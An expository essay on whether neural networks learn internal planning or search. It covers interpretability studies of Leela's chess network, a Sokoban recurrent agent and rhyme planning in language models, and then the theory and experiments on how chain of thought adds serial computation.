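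A more recent program has surpassed the best human players at Generals.io, another game of this type. It is a real-time strategy game in which players expand across a map that they can only partly see. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer policy with an ordinary policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely when they lead to better results than expected. The only reward was for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, and it finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the public server. The policy was not trained to imitate the results of search, so reward alone can train a policy to a superhuman level in at least some games that call for long-term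 planning.

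## What look-ahead trained networks perform internally

A strong rating doesn't show how a network picks its moves. Leela's network may pick knight to g6 because it has computed that the rook will give mate on h4, or because sacrifices near a trapped king won many of the games it was trained on. The move is the same either way, so to tell the difference, researchers have to examine the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output.

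### Three tests for internal planning

Reinforcement learning researchers usually define planning as consulting a world model, a definition that excludes any agent trained without one. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) proposed a definition that such an agent could meet. Under their definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The agent can make these predictions by any method.

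Researchers test for these properties with a few standard methods. *Probing* trains a small classifier to read some fact, such as where a box will go, from the network's activations. *Activation patching* copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another, to see whether the output changes accordingly. *Ablation* switches off part of the network, usually by setting its activations to zero, to see what stops working.

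Probing alone is weak evidence that a network plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later numbers, but writing them takes no planning. Patching and ablation can show that a network uses the information a probe finds. Evaluation is the hardest property to establish, because it requires evidence that the network dropped a plan because of where it would lead.

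### The Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network for such games. It learns from reward alone, without a world model or search program, yet it rivals MuZero at Sokoban.

The most-studied version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of sequential computation. Unlike Leela's network, it is recurrent, because it reuses the same weights in every round and keeps its memory from one move to the next. It also uses the same weights at every square of the grid, and its memory has a separate set of numbers for each square.

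Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent and probed it for two facts about each square: from which direction the agent would next enter it, and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. "Never" was also a possible answer. If $g$ is the list of 32 activations that one layer stores for a square, the probe's score for answer $k$ is

$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g,$$

where $w_k$ is a list of weights that the probe has learned. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted directions as arrows, the arrows mostly joined into routes from boxes to targets.

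The plans also improved with more computation. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the probes predicted its later behavior more accurately. In some levels, the agent first planned a direct route, then replaced it with a longer one when the direct route was blocked. In others, it changed which box would go to which target. These revisions suggest that the agent evaluates its plans, but the evidence consists of selected examples.

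The evidence that the agent uses its plans is stronger. The weights used to read a direction from a square can also be used to write one there, by changing $g$ to $g + w_k$. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route, then wrote "never" along the short one and the first direction of the long one. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed, compared with about 30% for random weights of the same size. Sending a box the long way worked in 56% of cases at the first layer and 81% at the third, compared with 32% and 4% for random weights.

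Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm that produces these plans. They found that the plan can be read without a probe. Each layer has 32 *channels*, each holding one number for every square. They call 59 of the 96 channels *path channels*. In these, a high number at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction.

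The network builds a route from both ends. It first marks a few squares next to each box and each target. Small blocks of weights, called *plan extension kernels*, then extend these marks from square to square, forward from the box and backward from the target. If a box has to go two squares down and then two right, the "down" marks spread from the box and the "right" marks spread back from the target until they meet at the corner. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

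Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels. The same kernels carry these numbers back along a blocked route, erasing its last few steps so that another route can replace it. When a box has two possible routes, the channels for different directions suppress one another, and only the stronger route stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes. When they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

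This mechanism is better evidence of evaluation than the examples from the probes. The kernels encode where a box ends up after each move, so they are part of a world model, and the negative numbers cancel a route because of what lies at its end.

To test the importance of the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what they had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5%. The number of channels explains only part of this difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%. Extra thinking time had a smaller effect. When the network saw the first position ten times before it had to move, it solved 4.7% more levels.

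Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, the kind of learned optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. As evidence, they cite its planning process and its path channels, which rate possible moves somewhat like a value function does. These ratings differ from the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step. The path channels don't record how long a route is, but the agent still usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet first.

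The claim that the agent is a mesa-optimizer is reasonable as a description of how it chooses routes, but weaker if a mesa-optimizer must represent its objective separately from its method. The attraction to targets is built into the weights that start each route, and Taufeeque and colleagues don't identify anywhere to insert a different objective. The method does extend to larger boards, though. After they multiplied the strength of the extension kernels by 1.4, an agent trained on 10×10 boards solved a 40×40 level.

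The DRC design suits Sokoban unusually well because a push has only local effects. Every square can therefore follow the same rule in parallel, and the network can use the same kernels in every round. A feedforward network mostly lacks this saving from recursion. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a feedforward Sokoban agent, so recurrence may not be essential.

### Later moves inside Leela

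Leela's network can't rerun its layers, and a chess move can change the situation across the whole board. Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead using puzzles that have a single winning line and are hard to judge without considering later moves. They kept only the puzzles that Leela solved.

Their first test used activation patching. They changed each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that greatly affected Leela's output but hardly affected that of a weaker network. They then copied activations from the changed position into Leela's run on the original, one square at a time. Patching the destination squares of the first and third moves had unusually large effects on Leela's output. In the paper's opening puzzle, these squares are g6, where the knight moves first, and h4, where the rook arrives two plies later. This suggests that Leela's choice of the knight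 move depends on what it has stored at h4.

An *attention head* moves information between squares, and each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible links. In Leela, a head in one of the last layers carries information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. Removing only this link had an outsized effect on the probability of the correct move. A probe could also predict the third move from the activations, and in a replication its accuracy reached 90% on puzzles that Leela solved.

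These experiments establish that Leela represents later moves and uses them, which satisfies two of the three tests. They don't establish the third, evaluation, because they follow a single line of play and don't show whether Leela compared it with another. They also use only puzzles chosen to require look-ahead, so they don't show how often Leela relies on look-ahead in ordinary positions.

### Solutions that the output discards

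Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) report the replication in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which examines whether Leela plays the moves that its look-ahead finds. They used the *logit lens*, which shows what move the network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. To do this, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the network's output stage.

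The moves chosen this way made sense, and they improved in later layers. Their rating was about 1,000 after the sixth layer, only 1,117 after the twelfth, and 2,268 after the last. The type of move favored also changed. In one puzzle, early layers favored captures, middle layers favored checks, and the winning knight sacrifice ranked first only at the end.

In many other puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer, but the network ultimately chose a different one. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Nearly half ended in checkmate. In 97% of cases, Leela's value estimate was higher after the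 correct move than after the move it chose.

Look-ahead still worked in these positions. The destination of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and a probe predicted the move with up to 79% accuracy. In 61.6% of the puzzles, removing the single link that Jenner and colleagues identified did more damage than removing all 4,095 of the head's other links.

The later layers increasingly favored safe play. Sandmann and colleagues measured this with the scoring terms of an old version of Stockfish, which rate features such as king safety. They then *steered* the network by adding a chosen direction to its activations, to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on its moves. When they did this near the end of the network, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

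Steering may have done more than restore solutions the network had already found. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward aggressive moves, so a push toward aggression would help even where look-ahead had found no solution. The overall gain was modest, from 88.6% to 92.4%, because the steered network also failed some puzzles it had previously solved.

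When Sandmann and colleagues ran, on these positions, the search that produces Leela's training targets, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the training objective didn't cause the error. If these positions had appeared in training, the policy would have learned to play the sacrifice. They were probably too rare to appear, so the network learned a preference for safety that works in most games. The result is an amortization gap in which the network computed the correct move, but its final layers overrode it with that preference.

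Lin, Jin and colleagues later found a similar problem in BT4, another Leela network (*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, 2026). They broke the network's computation into *features*, directions in the activations that each correspond roughly to one idea, such as "an enemy rook covers this square". For each candidate move, they traced which features affected its probability and how those features affected one another.

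In one position, White could checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, but the network slightly preferred another move, partly because of a white pawn on g2 that has no bearing on the checkmate. The network chose the mate when Lin and colleagues either removed the g2 pawn or switched off the feature that detected it.

| Move | Original position | Pawn removed | Pawn feature switched off |
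|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

A program that tried each move and looked for checkmate wouldn't make this mistake. Lin and colleagues trace it to features that give too much weight to defense, a bias similar to the preference for safety that Sandmann and colleagues found.

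They also compared the 100 most influential features behind each of the network's top two moves. The overlap, measured as shared features divided by all features in either set, averaged 7.05%, which is about 13 shared features out of each set's 100. It fell to 1.63%, or about three shared features, in positions where the network was confident. Switching off a feature also affected other features for the same move much more than features for the other move.

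BT4 therefore seems to assess its candidate moves in parallel, mostly with separate features. It could be running a shallow search that scores many moves at once, but it could equally be using a large set of pattern detectors that raise the scores of different moves. Lin and colleagues did find look-ahead in one example, where they traced a fuller chain of computation than Jenner and colleagues had. They didn't show that the network follows several lines of play and chooses between their outcomes.

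### Planning toward a rhyme

When a language model writes a token, it can use activations from its earlier forward passes as well as the text so far. It could therefore choose a word in advance and write toward it without the plan appearing in the text.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found look-ahead in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "a powerful habit". When they inserted an unrelated word such as "green", the model ended the line with that word instead of a rhyme.

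Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general test in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. A feature counts as planning if it promotes a particular later token and if suppressing it early changes the next token, changes something in between, and makes the later token disappear. If a feature promotes the later token but matters only immediately before the model writes it, the model is improvising.

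By this test, Google's small Gemma-2-2B improvised the same rhyme. It ended its line with "a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" had no effect until the last word. It sometimes planned on programming tasks. One task was to sort pairs by their second element, which requires the index 1 near the end of the command. A feature for "1" was active eight tokens earlier, where the model could either add a comma or close the bracket. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket, and the program failed.

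Nainani and colleagues examined 60 programming tasks that the model had solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the rest. In some of the unclassified tasks, suppressing a feature turned the output into nonsense, and in others the later word was already in the prompt. The base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure it had two competing plans for a formula, and suppressing the wrong one produced the correct answer. Instruction training therefore seems to have improved the choice of plan more than the ability to plan, although 13 tasks is a small sample.

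In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest task, a model has to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an". To choose "an", it must already represent "accountant" internally. Of the five Qwen-3 models they analyzed in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. It had features for "accountant" that raised the probability of "an", and switching these off made it less accurate. The 4-billion and 8-billion models had similar but less reliable features.

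Planning a whole line of verse was much harder for these models. Hanna and Ameisen found that the 14-billion-parameter model mostly wrote its second line without regard to the rhyme, then retrieved the sound it needed from the first line near the end. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the final word of the second, but the words before it didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original line did.

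Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", they calculated

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sick}}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation at the end of lines with each rhyme, and added $s$ to the activations at the end of the first line. This changed the final word of the second line and also the words before it. They then deleted the first line and the last word, and asked the model to finish what was left. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance would predict. Maar and colleagues call such planning universal in language models.

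That claim seems too strong. Steering at the last word of the first line may only change which word the model later attends to, much as editing the prompt would. The changes to the intermediate words are better evidence, but for Qwen-3, which both groups tested, these results conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's. The two groups measured the effect differently, so it isn't clear which result is right.

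Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguish between a rhyme that a model stores and one that it uses. In the largest models of three families, with up to 70 billion parameters, a probe could read the upcoming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a line with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of completions switched to the new rhyme. The replacement had almost no effect in every other model they tested, because those models used the last word of the first line instead. A probe alone would have suggested planning at the line break in all three families.

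These studies show that some language models represent a later word and use it to choose earlier ones. None of them shows a model rejecting a rhyme after predicting the line it would require. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both candidates in Claude's case, but Claude may have chosen one only because its features were more active.

### Search, learned routines or heuristics

The evidence is consistent with networks learning to search, learning narrow routines that resemble search, or combining many heuristics whose results look planned. Different networks may well do different things.

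The Sokoban agent is the best case for explicit search. It generates routes when it has to act, represents where each push leads, abandons routes that fail and chooses among the rest. This fits the definition, although the agent compares routes crudely. The routine is also narrow, because all of its parts are specific to moving boxes around a grid. Nobody has observed Leela comparing lines of play, so on present evidence its look-ahead does not qualify as search. The rhyme mechanisms are even narrower than the Sokoban agent's routine, and "routine" describes them better than "search".

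The strongest evidence that networks learn heuristics comes from outside games. As Sandmann and colleagues note, Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that networks can do arithmetic with an ensemble of heuristics instead of a general algorithm. Arithmetic has simple, exact methods, so if training doesn't reliably produce those, there is less reason to expect it to produce a general search method. But this doesn't rule out search in other tasks, and the Sokoban agent shows that networks can learn more than heuristics.

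*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a 2022 training program for AI safety researchers, predicts that networks will use "a messy stack of heuristics" with some search-like parts rather than a clean procedure such as MCTS. It compares a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster has no time to search and relies on intuitions shaped by years of slower analysis.

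Its main argument, like Vendrov's, is that search is a poor use of limited computation. If a network with $n$ layers could run only $n$ steps of MCTS, it would probably play better by using those layers for heuristics. A reader replied that a network can do so much in parallel that repeating the search step in every layer could be worthwhile, especially if a general search process reduced its error on many tasks. The discussion also included a 12-layer transformer that learned from examples in its input about as well as a small network trained for 5,000 steps of gradient descent. The reader took this as evidence of an internal optimization process, but 12 layers could hardly run 5,000 such steps in sequence, so the transformer must have reached a similar result in some other way.

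The essay also predicted that networks would not solve optimization problems by applying the same procedure repeatedly. The Sokoban agent does this, but it is recurrent, and the essay had said that recurrent designs would require rethinking its arguments. The small transformers that Saparov and colleagues trained on graph search are a more direct counterexample, because they were feedforward and merged sets of reachable points in layer after layer.

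The evidence better supports another of the essay's predictions, that a language model would use different circuits for chess and Go even though the same search algorithm could handle both. None of these studies tested that pair of games, but Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry a rhyme in one model contribute little when it answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen likewise describe Qwen-3's planning abilities as piecemeal. They think a model learns to plan for a particular task when doing so reduces its error enough to justify the resources it takes, which would explain why larger models plan more and why models learn to plan for common tasks first.

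They also suggest that ordinary language-model training does little to encourage planning. The model predicts each next token of an existing text, so if it wrongly predicts "a", it still continues from the article in the text. In reinforcement learning on its own output, the model would have to continue from the tokens it chose, which might produce more planning. The models in these studies are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and several of the abilities increased with model size.

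None of these studies shows a general search procedure that accepts arbitrary goals. The Sokoban agent can handle targets in new places, but its only goal is to put boxes on them. Leela uses look-ahead only to win at chess. Claude comes closest in one respect, because it will end a line with whatever word researchers insert, but this flexibility is limited to the choice of word. A convincing demonstration would require changing the goal itself, for example by asking the Sokoban agent to keep every box off the targets, and showing that the same machinery produces a suitable new plan.

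## How chain of thought moves planning out of the forward pass

The language models that prepared a rhyme in advance didn't write the plan down. The leading models now write at length before they answer, which greatly increases the computation used for each answer. A model that can't fit a search into its layers can write the first step, read it back and continue.

### From the last layer back to the first

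When a transformer processes a token, each layer reads what the layer below has computed for that token and earlier ones. A result from layer 40 is therefore available only from layer 41 on, even when the model processes later tokens. If a calculation takes 200 dependent steps and each step needs a layer, a 64-layer model can't finish it in one forward pass. A longer prompt doesn't help, because it doesn't add layers.

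Writing tokens lets a model do more serial computation than a single forward pass allows. The last layer determines each token, which is then fed into the first layer, so the next pass can continue from what the previous one found. If every token depends on the one before it, 1,000 tokens from a 64-layer model allow up to 64,000 layers of serial work instead of 64. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in "effective depth" in proportion to the length of the text.

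The figure of 64,000 is a maximum. A model that writes 1,000 dots gets no extra depth, because the dots are the same whatever the earlier passes computed. Even a meaningful token from a vocabulary of 131,072 can convey only 17 bits, while the activations behind it consist of thousands of numbers. Later passes can read those activations directly, but only from a higher layer than the one that produced them. A result has to fit into the text for a later pass to use it from layer 1.

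Each token also requires a full forward pass, so a chain of 1,000 tokens takes roughly 1,000 times as much computation as a one-token answer, and the passes have to run one after another. In Braun's chess experiments, using MCTS to organize about 1,000 network evaluations raised the network's rating by 1,267 points. MCTS uses a program to determine what each evaluation is for, whereas in a chain of thought the text the model writes determines this.

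### How many tokens a problem needs

Suppose a model is given the starting order of five different cups and a list of several hundred rearrangements, and has to give the final order. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that no TC⁰ circuit family can do this for lists of every length. The task is easy for a model that writes down the order after each rearrangement, because each step requires only the last order it wrote and the next rearrangement.

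Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it may write. Let $\mathrm{CoT}(t)$ be the problems it can solve with $t$ tokens on an input of length $n$, and $\mathrm{TIME}(t)$ those that a simple computer, a Turing machine, can solve in about $t$ steps. They proved that

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2),$$

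where the tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors. The left side holds because the model can carry out one step of the machine per token. The squares on the right reflect the fact that every pass can look back at all the earlier tokens.

| Tokens written | For $n$ = 1,000, roughly | What the model can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| $\log n$ | 10 | At most, problems that need very little memory |
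| $n$ | 1,000 | Any problem of tracking a system with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| $n^2$ | 1,000,000 | Whether a route exists through a graph of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | – | Exactly the problems in P |

Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of tokens helps. They also note that a polynomial number of passes through a large model probably takes too much computation to be practical. The positive results assume idealized attention and a small change to the standard transformer.

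Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, obtained a similar result in terms of circuits. They assumed that each number inside the network has a fixed number of bits, as in real hardware. Without written steps, such a transformer can only solve problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve, and those circuits can't even count. With $T$ tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ gates can. In effect, the model can write the output of one gate at a time and look up earlier outputs as needed.

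Feng and colleagues asked how large a network must be to do ordinary mathematics with and without writing out the steps. Two of their tasks were evaluating an arithmetic expression and solving a set of linear equations, both using remainders after division by a prime instead of ordinary numbers. To answer immediately, a network with a fixed number of layers would have to grow faster than any power of the input's length, assuming that TC⁰ is smaller than a slightly larger class of parallel computations. A network that writes out the solution can do both tasks with constant width, using five layers for the expressions and four for the equations.

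The argument extends to dynamic programming, which solves a problem by solving a series of smaller ones and reusing the results. Planning backwards through a Markov decision process is one example. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's theorem implies that a highly parallel network probably can't do this in one pass, but a model can do it by generating a polynomial number of tokens, because the problem is in P.

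Written reasoning removes the limit on serial depth, but it doesn't reduce the total computation a problem requires. In Feng and Zhong's environment of logical formulas, a model could write out one setting of the variables after another, but no polynomial number of tokens would always be enough unless P equals NP. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if the number of tokens is unlimited, and cites work that calculates the minimum number of tokens needed for various natural problems.

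Chain of thought makes a transformer more powerful by returning results to the first layer, and those results don't have to be text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that a transformer that loops its activations can perform any deterministic computation that chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds.

All these theorems concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its parameters. Feng and colleagues also tested what small transformers learn, training them on the two mathematical tasks and two standard dynamic programming exercises. Models that had to answer without intermediate steps mostly scored below 60%. Models trained on enough worked solutions learned to write correct ones, and did well even on inputs longer than those in training. Li and colleagues found the same contrast on problems such as tracking rearrangements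 and evaluating circuits, where even very shallow networks succeeded if they wrote out the steps.

### What a model has worked out before it writes

Several groups have found that a model's activations early in its chain of thought predict its final answer. If the model has already done the reasoning by then, the text adds little. The theorems make that implausible for long serial problems, but most questions people ask a language model aren't long serial problems.

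*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities on 12 tasks. Three require an explicit procedure, such as finding the largest sum of any subsequence in a list of numbers. Five involve mathematics or logic puzzles, and four mostly test knowledge or reading. Xu and colleagues studied Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers, and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning. The smaller model wrote chains of about 1,000 characters, compared with more than 10,000 for Qwen3. Xu and colleagues expected its more direct reasoning to show as much planning as they could hope to find.

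For each layer, a probe was trained to predict the final answer from the activations at any point in the chain. The Parity task is to determine whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The table shows the probability that each layer's probe assigned to the correct answer as the model counted through the last digits, where 0.50 is chance.

| Digits left to count | 7B model trained on the tasks | Qwen3-32B |
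|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

With one digit left, a model that looked one step ahead would already have the answer, but the probe did not find it. A second task, Cycle, lists links that form either one large ring or two smaller ones and asks whether two points are connected. The probe could read the answer to this task only after the model had written out a complete path or ring.

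Without written reasoning, both models scored close to chance on these two tasks. Xu and colleagues relate this to the theoretical limits on a single forward pass, but the connection is weak for Parity. A few layers can distinguish odd from even if their numerical precision is high enough to hold the count, and Li and colleagues report that a single layer is enough in practice. Qwen3 has 64 layers and still failed, perhaps because it can write the count down and so never had to learn to do this in a single pass.

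A model can also have a plan without having the answer, just as someone who decides to go through a sequence digit by digit won't know the result until the end. Xu and colleagues therefore trained other probes to predict the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning. For each of the next two tokens, the correct one was generally among the probe's five best guesses more than half the time, and accuracy then declined. The probes predicted further ahead on Parity and Cycle, where the text follows a regular pattern. They predicted the length of the reasoning well for Parity, where it simply grows with the length of the sequence, but poorly for Cycle, where it depends on the path between the two points. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models plan only a short distance ahead, although a probe can miss information stored in a form it can't decode.

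On easier tasks such as CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the probe's accuracy instead jumped within the first few tokens. This early signal was a rough guess, less accurate on almost all tasks than the answer the model gave when made to respond without reasoning. Earlier findings that models have the answer in advance, and theoretical arguments that they can't, can therefore both be right about different tasks.

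Xu and colleagues used the early guess to decide when a model could skip the rest of its reasoning. They checked the probe's confidence after each model had written five tokens, and if it was high enough, they made the model answer directly.

| Share of questions with reasoning skipped | 7B model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 40.2% | 16.2% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 30.4% | 12.4% |
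| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 7% | 1.2% |
| Parity | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all tasks | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| Change in average accuracy | −0.47 points | −0.03 points |

For Qwen3, the method barely reduced accuracy, but it skipped reasoning on only about one question in 36 across all the tasks. It also requires a fixed set of possible answers. Where the method skipped reasoning matters more than how often, because it never did so when the model needed to count.

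Xu and colleagues also found that a small part of the text accounts for most of the uncertainty. They used Qwen3's confidence in the tokens it wrote to predict whether its answers were correct. When they averaged confidence over the entire chain, which had more than 7,000 tokens on average, a correct chain ranked above an incorrect one 72% of the time. Using only the 100 least certain tokens raised this to 78%. Most tokens continue a sentence or calculation in the obvious way, and a small number determine the direction of the reasoning. A chain of 7,000 tokens therefore likely contains far fewer than 7,000 dependent steps.

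### When written reasoning is search

Long serial computation isn't necessarily search. The written solutions that Feng and colleagues used for linear equations follow Gaussian elimination, which is close to the method Ivan Vendrov gave as an example of solving problems without search. Counting digits isn't search either. To qualify as explicit search, the text has to contain alternatives and predictions of where they lead, and it has to affect the choice between them.

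Researchers can train a model to write text of this kind. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. If the numbers are 2, 5, 7 and 8 and the target is 27, the text of a search might begin with 2 × 5 = 10, 10 + 7 = 17 and 17 + 8 = 25. It would then record that 25 misses the target, return to the original numbers, and continue with 2 × 7 = 14, 14 + 5 = 19 and 19 + 8 = 27. Gandhi and colleagues generated such texts with simple search programs, kept the mistakes in, and trained a small transformer on them from scratch.

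The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that only 57% of the 500,000 training examples reached the target. A model trained on this set, including the failed attempts, solved about 25 percentage points more problems than one trained only on the shortest correct solutions. After further training on its own successful attempts, it also solved 36% of a set of problems it had previously failed. Some of these were problems that none of the programs it learned from could solve, so it had learned to do more than repeat their moves.

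Writing a search down takes many tokens. With four numbers and four operations per pair, Countdown has 6 × 4 possible first steps, 3 × 4 second steps and 4 last steps, or 1,152 complete calculations. At 50 tokens each, writing them all out would take 57,600 tokens. As *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) explains, complete searches can be longer than the text a model can handle. Gandhi and colleagues therefore used programs that followed only promising branches. This kept the records short, but the programs missed more solutions.

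Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues applied the same idea to the route-finding algorithm A* in *Better Planning with Transformers via Search Dynamics Bootstrapping* (2024). They trained a transformer to write out A*'s steps on Sokoban puzzles, followed by the plan. They then had it generate many searches and trained it further on those that found an equally good plan in fewer steps. The final model, Searchformer, found optimal plans for 93.7% of new puzzles, with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the original A* program. Each round of training moved some of the work from the written search into the model's parameters.

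*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek et al., DeepMind, 2024) compares two ways of adding search to a language model that plays chess, a chess variant with shuffled starting positions, Connect Four and Hex. In external search, a program runs MCTS and calls the model to predict and evaluate the position after each move, so it needs no separate game engine. In internal search, the model writes out a tree of possible moves itself and then chooses one. Both methods made the model play much better than it did without search, and the system reached grandmaster level in chess while examining far fewer positions than a conventional engine. An external program is guaranteed to record and use every result, whereas a model that writes its own tree can get a position wrong or overlook a branch. However, internal search doesn't require anyone to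 build a search program for each new kind of problem.

Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to solve problems in writing, often backtrack even though nobody gave them a search algorithm. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) compared a small Qwen model with a small Llama model after identical training on Countdown, and found that Qwen improved much more. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon failing approaches, while Llama mostly did not. After the researchers showed Llama some examples of these behaviors, it improved about as much as Qwen.

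Backtracking isn't always the best use of tokens. A developer can instead have the model write many short, independent attempts and keep one that works. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues compared the two methods using equal computation, and found that independent attempts did better on Countdown while backtracking did better on Sudoku. They suggest that training on records of a fixed search algorithm can limit a model to a poor strategy and discourage it from reasoning without writing out the steps. Reinforcement learning then considerably improved the models that could backtrack, but had limited and mixed effects on the others.

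### Learned steps and compared outcomes

Every token in a written search still comes from a forward pass, and each pass is an amortized response. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) objects on this basis that asking a model for steps constrains it to imitate the form of reasoning it saw in training, so we should expect it to generalize poorly and imitate bad arguments fluently. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) argues that models tend to follow whatever path their existing biases suggest and struggle to explore others. That description predates most models trained at length to reason, and it fits them less well.

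Some experiments suggest that the style of reasoning is a habit. Li and colleagues cite findings that worked examples in a prompt can help a model even if their steps are wrong. In the Countdown experiments with Llama, examples that showed backtracking but ended in wrong answers helped about as much as correct ones. The model was evidently learning when to write something like "this doesn't work, go back", just as it learns responses to other types of situations.

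A search can consist entirely of learned responses. AlphaZero's network proposes and evaluates moves in single forward passes, but the program still chooses a move by comparing outcomes. A search written out in a chain of thought works the same way if the model continues, goes back or stops depending on what it wrote at the end of a branch. The learned habit of backtracking then plays the role of the selection formula in Monte Carlo tree search.

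Researchers can test whether a particular chain of thought works like this. In the Countdown example, they could change the result of the first branch from 25 to 27 and see whether the model stops there. If it goes on to the second branch anyway, it is only imitating a search. Xu and colleagues' results on Parity and Cycle fit the view that the model uses the text to compute the answer, since the answer wasn't readable until the text had produced what the answer depended on. Their results on CommonsenseQA are more compatible with the text mainly elaborating on an early guess.

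A real comparison can also be a poor one. A model that compares only two of hundreds of possible approaches, using unreliable estimates of where they lead, still meets the definition of explicit search, but its choice will depend mostly on which two its policy proposed. Shannon's chess program would have had the same weakness with a bad function for selecting moves.

### Training written reasoning back into a single pass

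AlphaZero trains its policy to reproduce what its search found, and developers can similarly train a language model to reproduce the conclusions of its written reasoning. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer questions using a deliberate method, kept the answers on which repeated attempts agreed, and trained the model to give those answers without the intermediate text.

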